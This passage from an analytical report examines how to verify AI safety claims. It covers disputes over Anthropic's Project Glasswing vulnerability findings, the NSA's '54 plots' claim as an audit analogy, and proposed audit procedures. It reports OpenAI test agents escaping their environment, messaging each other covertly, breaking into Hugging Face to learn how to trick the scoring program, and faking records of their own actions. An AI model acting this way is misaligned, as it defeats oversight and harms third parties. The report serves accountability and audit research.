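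Reviewers found a bigger problem with the severity ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also complained that Anthropic does not publish the measurements behind its ratings, so outsiders cannot find out why they differ from the maintainers' ratings.

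Anthropic replies on its dashboard that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. It also reports that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But of the 302 findings that Claude called critical, the firms agreed on only 170. The 1,868 findings also all come from Anthropic's public list. The company gives priority to severe findings, so the list probably leaves out many that the firms had rated lower than Claude did.

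### Whether the flaws were new

Even if a flaw is new to the software's owner, somebody else might have reported it a week later. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. An earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), cites a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library, that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the same problems, because many people now have capable AI tools.

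VulnCheck also cites a jump in duplicates on Anthropic's public list, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. This appears to be a misreading. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic marks findings that repeat someone else's report as "withdrawn", and the 419 withdrawn entries also include some it replaced for other reasons. The duplicates do show that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice, which is why it lowered three of its published totals in November.

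The best evidence on what Mythos Preview added comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviews the public evidence. It separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

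The answer was less clear for finding flaws. The number of severe flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people may have found more flaws only because they searched more. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

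### How many have been patched

Attackers can still use a flaw that its owner hasn't fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first figures in May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches.

VulnCheck gives a much lower number, 217, which is how many entries Anthropic's public list marked as fixed. Neither side has reconciled the two counts. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period, which may explain some of the gap. The choice of denominator matters even more:

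| Calculation | Share patched |
|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed ÷ 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 629 known patches ÷ 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 known patches ÷ 5,087 reported flaws | 12% |

The two smaller figures count unreported flaws as ones the maintainers failed to fix. They are reasonable measures of the whole project's progress, but not of how maintainers respond to a report.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have a known patch after more than five months, although some of the 1,596 may have turned out to be duplicates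 or false alarms.

Anthropic has tried to relieve the overload. TNW (2026) reported in August that the company was offering $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic announced the scanner that curl later joined and said that a shortage of people to check findings still limited the work (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Critics reply that the scanner moves the checking to volunteers. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic to respond to VulnCheck's criticisms but had received no answer when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* was published on 11 November.

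The dashboard leaves out repairs that partners made to flaws they found in their own products. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The number of repairs is therefore higher than 629, perhaps much higher. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

### What attackers would have done

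If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, some attackers would probably have used it to find some of the same flaws. The model is also good at writing exploits, which would have helped them use what they found. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. But defenders would have had the model too, and nobody knows which side would have been faster.

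Other evidence suggests limits to the danger. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-assisted attacks in the first half of the year still used AI to support existing methods.

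VulnCheck argues that attackers have little use for the flaws. It counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. But attackers would also leave few traces if owners were fixing the flaws in time, a weakness of any argument based on few recorded attacks. The exploitation of one flaw, in the publishing platform Ghost, shows that attackers wanted at least one of them, but it happened despite the project, so it is not an averted attack.

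The normal rate of exploitation gives a rough baseline. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same as for all flaws. Applied to the known patches:

629 × 0.013 ≈ 8

On this estimate, the open-source patches removed about eight flaws that attackers would have used. The true number could be lower, because the 1.3% describes flaws that were already public, and attackers can more easily use a flaw they can read about. It could be higher if attackers had had access to Mythos Preview, or if some exploitation went unnoticed. Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes to light months or years later.

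Eight exploited flaws could have led to eight minor break-ins or one disaster. The most worrying published example is a flaw, since patched, in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. With Mythos Preview's exploit, an attacker could have forged the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a real bank. How much damage the flaw would have done depends on who found it first, what they wanted, and how soon someone noticed, which nobody can determine by studying the code.

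The unpatched flaws could provide better evidence. Anthropic has reported more than 4,400 flaws for which it knows of no patch. Whenever investigators discover that attackers are using a flaw, the company could check whether it was already on that list. If attackers kept finding flaws on the list, that would be good evidence that they would also have found the patched ones. The test would tend to understate the danger, because maintainers probably fix the worst flaws first and the remaining ones would be less attractive to attackers. Outsiders can't run this check because most of the list is secret.

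### Secrecy before a patch

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also asserted that Mythos is not better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the data Anthropic was withholding. Epoch AI, in a review published three days after Schneier's post, found the evidence on that point unclear, which supports the reader.

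Anthropic has a legitimate reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. The software industry customarily waits 90 days after discovery before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Schneier wrote on 8 June, only two months after the project's launch.

That reason is temporary, though. Garrity counted ten flaws past the 90-day limit in early June and more than 150 by late July, but the public list was not updated until the end of August. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows extensions and other exceptions, as Garrity notes. These may have covered some of the delay, but outsiders could not tell.

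Anthropic's public list, which it calls a ledger, uses a clever method to make secret findings partly checkable:

1. Anthropic writes a document describing the flaw and runs it through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text produces a different code.
2. It adds the code to the public list at the next update, which can be months later, and keeps the document secret.
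3. After the waiting period, it publishes the document.
4. Anyone can run the document through the same formula and check that the codes match.

A match proves that Anthropic had written that description by the time the code appeared, so the company can't read about someone else's discovery and later claim it. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, severe or new to its owner. The date beside each entry also needs care, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code went public. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates. It does not cover the flaws that partners found in their own software.

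Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer disclose the existence of any evidence that has to stay secret, explain which part of the argument it supports, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. For Project Glasswing, such reviewers could check a random sample of 300 of the partners' ten thousand findings, which would be enough to estimate the share that were real to within about six percentage points. The partners would have to agree, which may be easier now. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that Anthropic has loosened its confidentiality rules so that partners can share findings with other companies, regulators and the public.

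### Critics with something to sell

Several of the project's critics compete with Anthropic or sell related services. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and Garrity's posts end with an invitation to try its products. AISLE sells an AI system that finds flaws. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) advertised that the company had found six flaws in curl within days of Mythos reporting that it could find no more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model, and it engages the firms that check the model's findings. Maintainers who are tired of reports have a reason to reject them.

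These interests are useful in an adversarial review, because a competitor will spend weeks looking for a mistake that nobody else would bother to find. They are less of a problem when others can repeat the work. VulnCheck publishes its list of flaws credited to Anthropic, so anyone can count them. AISLE's six flaws are in the public catalogue, and they show that attackers might find something in code that Mythos Preview had searched thoroughly.

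Each side's interests mostly distort which figures it emphasises. VulnCheck led with 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, and Anthropic led with ten thousand severe flaws, most of which no outsider had checked. A formal review would make both sides justify the number they chose. So far, the two have mostly published without responding to each other. Anthropic has explained some differences on its dashboard, but nobody has gone through the objections one by one and recorded which ones Anthropic accepts.

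### Agreeing beforehand on what would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree before seeing the results on what would change their minds. This agreement makes it harder for them to raise a new objection after the claimant has answered the last one, which an ordinary reviewer can always do.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in 2023. The institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

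Neither group moved far towards the other, and the final medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. The two groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast things would happen and how the world generally works, which few events before 2030 could settle.

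Both sides learned from this result that they should not expect the next few years of evidence to bring them together, which was disappointing if the aim was agreement. The result also makes it harder for either side to claim later that a minor event proved them right.

A dispute about Project Glasswing should be easier, because several of the links are about software that people can test again. Anthropic and VulnCheck could choose 50 open-source projects and restore the code as it was before the patches. An outside team would then search it with the best model that was public in March 2026, spending as much on computing as Anthropic did. Using a model from before the patches matters, since a later one might have learned about the flaws in training. The two companies might agree on these terms:

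- If the older model finds more than 70% of the severe flaws, Anthropic concedes that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find them.
- If it finds fewer than 20%, VulnCheck concedes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws.
- Anything in between leaves the question open.

A high score would also mean that a public model could already find most of the flaws, so attackers could have found them without Mythos Preview. The patches would then look more valuable, and the decision to restrict Mythos Preview would look less important. Both companies should write down this interpretation in advance.

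## Auditors with access to raw incident data

Critics of Project Glasswing had to work mostly from what Anthropic chose to publish. An auditor with the raw incident data (the logs, conversations, alerts and internal decisions behind a company's summary) can also check what the summary left out. American counterterrorism provides a well-documented example of how much this access can change an assessment.

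### The 54 terrorist plots

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). They described two surveillance programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom and when, but not what they said. Under a different law, known as Section 702, it intercepted the messages of selected foreigners abroad. Officials cited a single number in defence of both programmes.

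*Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (ProPublica, 2013) traces the claim that the NSA's surveillance programmes thwarted 54 attacks. On 18 June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the programmes had supplied leads that helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events". A week later he said that in 54 cases they had "contributed to our understanding" and often helped to disrupt plots. By July a slide at one of his talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

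Politicians then strengthened the claim in several ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| A contribution became a rescue | Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the programmes had stopped attacks 54 times |
| Every case became a plot | Brad Wenstrup referred to 54 "specific plots", but 12 of the cases involved only material support, such as sending money |
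| Foreign cases became American | James Lankford placed all 54 plots in the United States, but only 13 cases had any connection to it |
| Two programmes became one | Joe Heck credited all 54 to Section 215 |

ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* lists at least six members of Congress, three television networks, the New York Times and President Obama among those who used the stronger wording. In October, under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, Alexander confirmed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had an American connection.

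The public could examine only four of the cases. The NSA said its surveillance had played the dominant role in just one, the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group. In another, officials credited the NSA with exposing a plan to attack a Danish newspaper, but ProPublica concluded that the tip had come from British intelligence.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read classified files, examined the two programmes separately in 2014. In its January report, the board reviewed the dozen cases in which officials said the phone records had contributed. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Moalin's case came closest, but he was not planning an attack, and the board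 thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

The July report on Section 702, by contrast, found that the interceptions had provided the first clue to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and had helped an existing investigation in about 20 more. Together these cases had led to well over 100 arrests.

Both programmes played a part in the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Under Section 702, the NSA intercepted an email from Zazi to an al-Qaeda address in Pakistan and alerted the FBI. The board concluded that the plot might have succeeded without that tip. The phone records added only a number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about. But the Associated Press pointed out that the FBI could have monitored the Pakistani address under older laws. The interception may therefore have averted an attack even if the new law was not needed to carry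 it out.

Two of the board's five members dissented from parts of the January report on the phone records. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme can be worth keeping even if it has not yet been the key to stopping an attack. This is a reasonable point about reducing risk, but it doesn't show that the phone records had already stopped attacks. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

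### What a company's threat report can support

AI companies now publish their own lists of disrupted plots. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes several of these cases.

The group in the title targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. It broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travellers to its own servers, stole software from a maker of military drones, and used Claude to work out the design of a drone's vision system. Whenever security products detected its hacking tools, it used Claude to find out why and change the tools.

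The evidence that this happened is fairly strong. Anthropic published technical traces of the attacks that other companies can look for in their own records, and Microsoft had investigated the hotel attacks separately. But these are mostly harms that the safeguards failed to prevent. Anthropic's term "disrupted" can only mean here that the group could no longer use those accounts. To show that this averted anything, an investigator would need to know what the group went on to do without Claude. Western governments attribute the group's operations to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which has many other tools.

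In another case, a suspected affiliate of a criminal group used one stolen password-like token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next morning would have come too late. Threat reports would be more informative if they gave the time between the first warning sign and the ban.

The biological cases support a weaker claim. Anthropic did not name the state-linked scientists, so outsiders cannot check the report against their own records. The report is evidence that Anthropic noticed suspicious research and cut off the researchers' access. That falls between the first and second rows in the table of four claims at the start, because the second requires that the user meant harm and Anthropic was unsure of the scientists' aims.

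Security experts mostly praised the report, but Martin notes that it gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the published cases are nearly all the serious ones or a handful out of thousands. It also isn't clear how often the same monitors flagged innocent people.

Critics have to be careful in how they use these reports, though. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google. Agranovich warned that some coverage would blame Claude for the attacks without mentioning that the public knows about them only because Anthropic investigated. If nobody encourages or requires companies to share such cases, he said, "they'll stop".

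### What the logs added at Hugging Face

The most detailed outside examination of an AI company's incident data so far covered the actions of AI agents, not human misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual protections switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

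OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the test solutions. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, also reported that the models had taken information that helped them score higher. At that point the public did not know how long the agents had run or whether they had worked together.

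Two staff members from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a much fuller account, reporting that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The programmer Willison called the size of this group the report's biggest revelation.

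The logs also changed the likely explanation for the agents' behavior. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They wanted to trick the program that scored the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and judged that about 60% mainly wanted information on the scoring and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, a developer who believed that the agents only wanted the answers might hide the answers better without addressing the stronger motive, which was to trick the scoring program.

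### How the choice of records changed the findings

METR almost had to base its conclusions on a skewed sample of records. OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, which favours agents that did what the investigators already knew about.

The team tested the collection by working backwards from the agents' messages:

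1. It drew 100 messages at random from the tens of thousands that the agents had sent.
2. It found that 15 of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face.
3. It looked for the agent that had written each of the 15 and found only three in the transcripts it had.

OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. METR had already written in its draft that the collection was incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit.

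This time OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided every transcript from the test that mentioned the agents' main message board between 7 and 13 July. Added to the earlier transcripts, these brought the total to about 1,300, which METR estimates cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The team could now follow who had written to whom. For example, it learned that a word it had taken for a project phase was usually the name of a single agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

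The fuller set also showed that agents had faked part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors therefore need a second record that the AI system can't reach, such as network logs held on a separate computer.

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the attackers. In one case, an analysis agent described a disguised attempt to plant code at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign of deliberate lying but doubts it would have noticed. An audit on this scale should have people check a random sample of the AI's judgments and, if possible, use a model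 from a different company.

OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. METR says only that the cyber classifiers, which were off during the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An auditor could check this by running the saved transcripts through the classifiers and noting the first action each would have stopped. Since the agents were very persistent, the auditor should also repeat the test in a properly sealed copy of the environment, several times each with the classifiers on and off.

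Such an experiment would come closer to observing H0 than anything possible with a human attacker, because a company can restart an AI agent from the same point as often as it likes. But the company has to keep the model available. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and METR could not run it.

### An audit step by step

Auditing a claim about human misuse would take more steps. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the AI-testing organisation proposes building audits around verifying or refuting a developer's specific safety claims. For a claim such as "our safeguards stopped people from making biological weapons", an audit could run as follows:

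1. The company states the claim, the period and the safeguards it covers.
2. The auditors publish their rule for choosing cases before they see any.
3. They draw cases from all the alerts, bans and refusals in that period, not from the company's list of examples.
4. They read the full conversations, along with a dated log of every change to the safeguards.
5. Specialists rate each user's intent and ability without knowing whether the safeguard blocked the request.
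6. Investigators find out what they can about what the users did afterwards, from the police and other AI companies.
7. The auditors publish the totals, the results, and any disagreements among themselves or with the company.

The log of changes is important because alerts can rise for reasons unrelated to attackers. If a company makes its classifier more sensitive on 1 March and alerts double that week, the new setting is the most likely explanation. The log also shows which protections were running when a particular user got through.

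The ratings have to be blind because people tend to judge a request as more dangerous once they know a system stopped it. The auditors can hide the outcome by cutting each conversation off just before the safeguard acted. To measure how often the raters are wrong, they should also mix in conversations whose correct rating they already know, such as a biology student's homework and a staged attempt by a specialist playing a terrorist.

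Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts in a year over biology questions and publishes 12 alarming cases. Auditors draw 300 of the 5,000 by lottery, and the judges decide that six belonged to people with both the intent and the ability to cause mass harm:

6 ÷ 300 × 5,000 = 100 accounts

A standard 95% interval runs from about 37 to 215. If the judges had found no such people among the 300, the upper bound would be 1%, or 50 accounts, by the rule of three.

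Now suppose that the judges also rated 1% of the known harmless conversations as dangerous, and recognised 90% of the staged attacks. The auditors can correct for both kinds of error:

true share = (share rated dangerous − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

(0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.011, or about 56 accounts

The correction lowers the estimate by almost half, even though the judges were right about 99% of the harmless conversations. When real attackers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the apparent attackers. The correction also adds uncertainty, so the auditors would need several hundred conversations whose correct labels are known to measure the error rates well.

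As with precursors to nuclear accidents, a few cases may account for most of the risk, and a random sample can easily miss them. The auditors should therefore read every case the company rated most severe and a random sample of the rest.

Auditors also need to look for attempts that set off no alert. If one conversation in a million comes from a serious attacker, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. A broad search would give auditors a smaller pool to sample from, such as every conversation that mentions any of a long list of pathogens and laboratory methods. As at OpenAI, the search rule should be simple enough for outsiders to judge what it might miss.

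An audit like this could establish how many capable people with bad intentions the safeguards had blocked. That would test the second of the four claims in the table, provided the investigators also found that those people did not get the same help elsewhere. Estimating whether any of them would have succeeded would still require uplift trials and event trees, but those estimates could at least start from a measured number of attempts.

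### Who has access now

No outside group has carried out an audit of this kind, though several have recently gained some of the access they would need. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested a common procedure on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic's stated reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, adds that the team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk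 assessors. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The published terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
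| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
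| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What readers can learn about the limits | Whether METR thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how much that mattered |

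Apollo Research's terms come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can't publish results about internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

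OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors have narrow assignments, only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

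Conversations with employees matter because employees can tell auditors what was not logged. An OpenAI employee told Booth, for instance, that the company closely monitors agents on its coding platform but did not by default monitor models undergoing tests, which run on a separate system. An auditor who saw only the alerts might have taken the lack of alerts from that system as a sign of good behaviour.

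METR's planned work at OpenAI is closer to the procedure above in one respect. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities and draw its own samples from the records of OpenAI's largest training run of this kind, including the alerts from its monitors. It will look for misconduct that OpenAI's tests missed.

OpenAI's first assessments all concern how models behave in training and internal use. None is designed to check how many would-be poisoners or weapon makers its safeguards have stopped. Auditors would need users' conversations and ban records to do that. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, whose biosecurity specialists would be well suited to judging the biology requests Anthropic blocks, if the company asked them to.

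### What companies have to report

All of this access is voluntary. Laws in California, New York and the European Union do require AI companies to report some incidents, but very few near misses.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer that materially raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
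| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |

The two American laws define "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Booth reports that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told him the bar is so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature first passed would have covered the break-in, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by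 OpenAI and others.

California's rule on deception covers one type of near miss, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. In Europe, the code of practice calls for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen. It also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which might include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

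None of these laws requires a company to report that it stopped someone from making a weapon. A rule modelled on the one for nuclear operators might cover every case in which a safeguard worked or failed against a user who apparently intended to cause mass harm. Companies would be more willing to comply if the reports were confidential and carried no automatic penalty. Since 1976, American aviation has had a confidential reporting system that gives pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment.

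Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company had revealed six more cases and introduced a new process for staff to report problems internally. But the count again has no denominator, and OpenAI decided which cases to publish.

### Privacy, dependence and the view from one company

Proper audits would involve strangers reading private conversations. A person who asks a chatbot about poison may be a novelist, a worried parent or the victim of a poisoning, and most of the people in any sample will have done nothing wrong. The auditors could reduce the intrusion by splitting the work. One team would replace names and other identifying details with code numbers, and the specialists would see only the text. If they judged a user dangerous, a separate investigator with legal authority could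 look up the code. This protects most users' privacy but makes the specialists' task harder, since a user's job or location can be the best clue to whether a question is innocent.

Auditors need some evidence that nobody should publish, such as a transcript in which a model explained how to make a weapon. They can report their ratings and explain their reasons in general terms, and let a second group of cleared specialists rate the same material.

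Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften their findings. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation apart from the free computing, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers can allow for this pressure because METR disclosed it, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to feel it.

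Auditors can also have a legal right of access but be unable to use it. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to start new investigations. An audit system for AI would be more reliable if several bodies had access, so that no company or government could stop all of them.

An auditor with complete access to one company's records still can't see what users do after they leave. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", but OpenAI did not notify the police about the users it banned after the ChatGPT lapse of 2025. Auditors can follow some banned users with help from other companies, for instance by comparing scrambled email addresses and payment details so that each company learns only about the users they have in common.

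Auditors can't trace every banned user, which limits what they can conclude. Suppose they trace 60% of the dangerous users a company banned and find that 30% of those continued their plans with another model, which is 18% of the total. The other 40% may all have given up or all have continued, so the true share is between 18% and 58%. The higher end is probably more realistic, because people who are good at hiding are also more likely to persist, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no records at any company.
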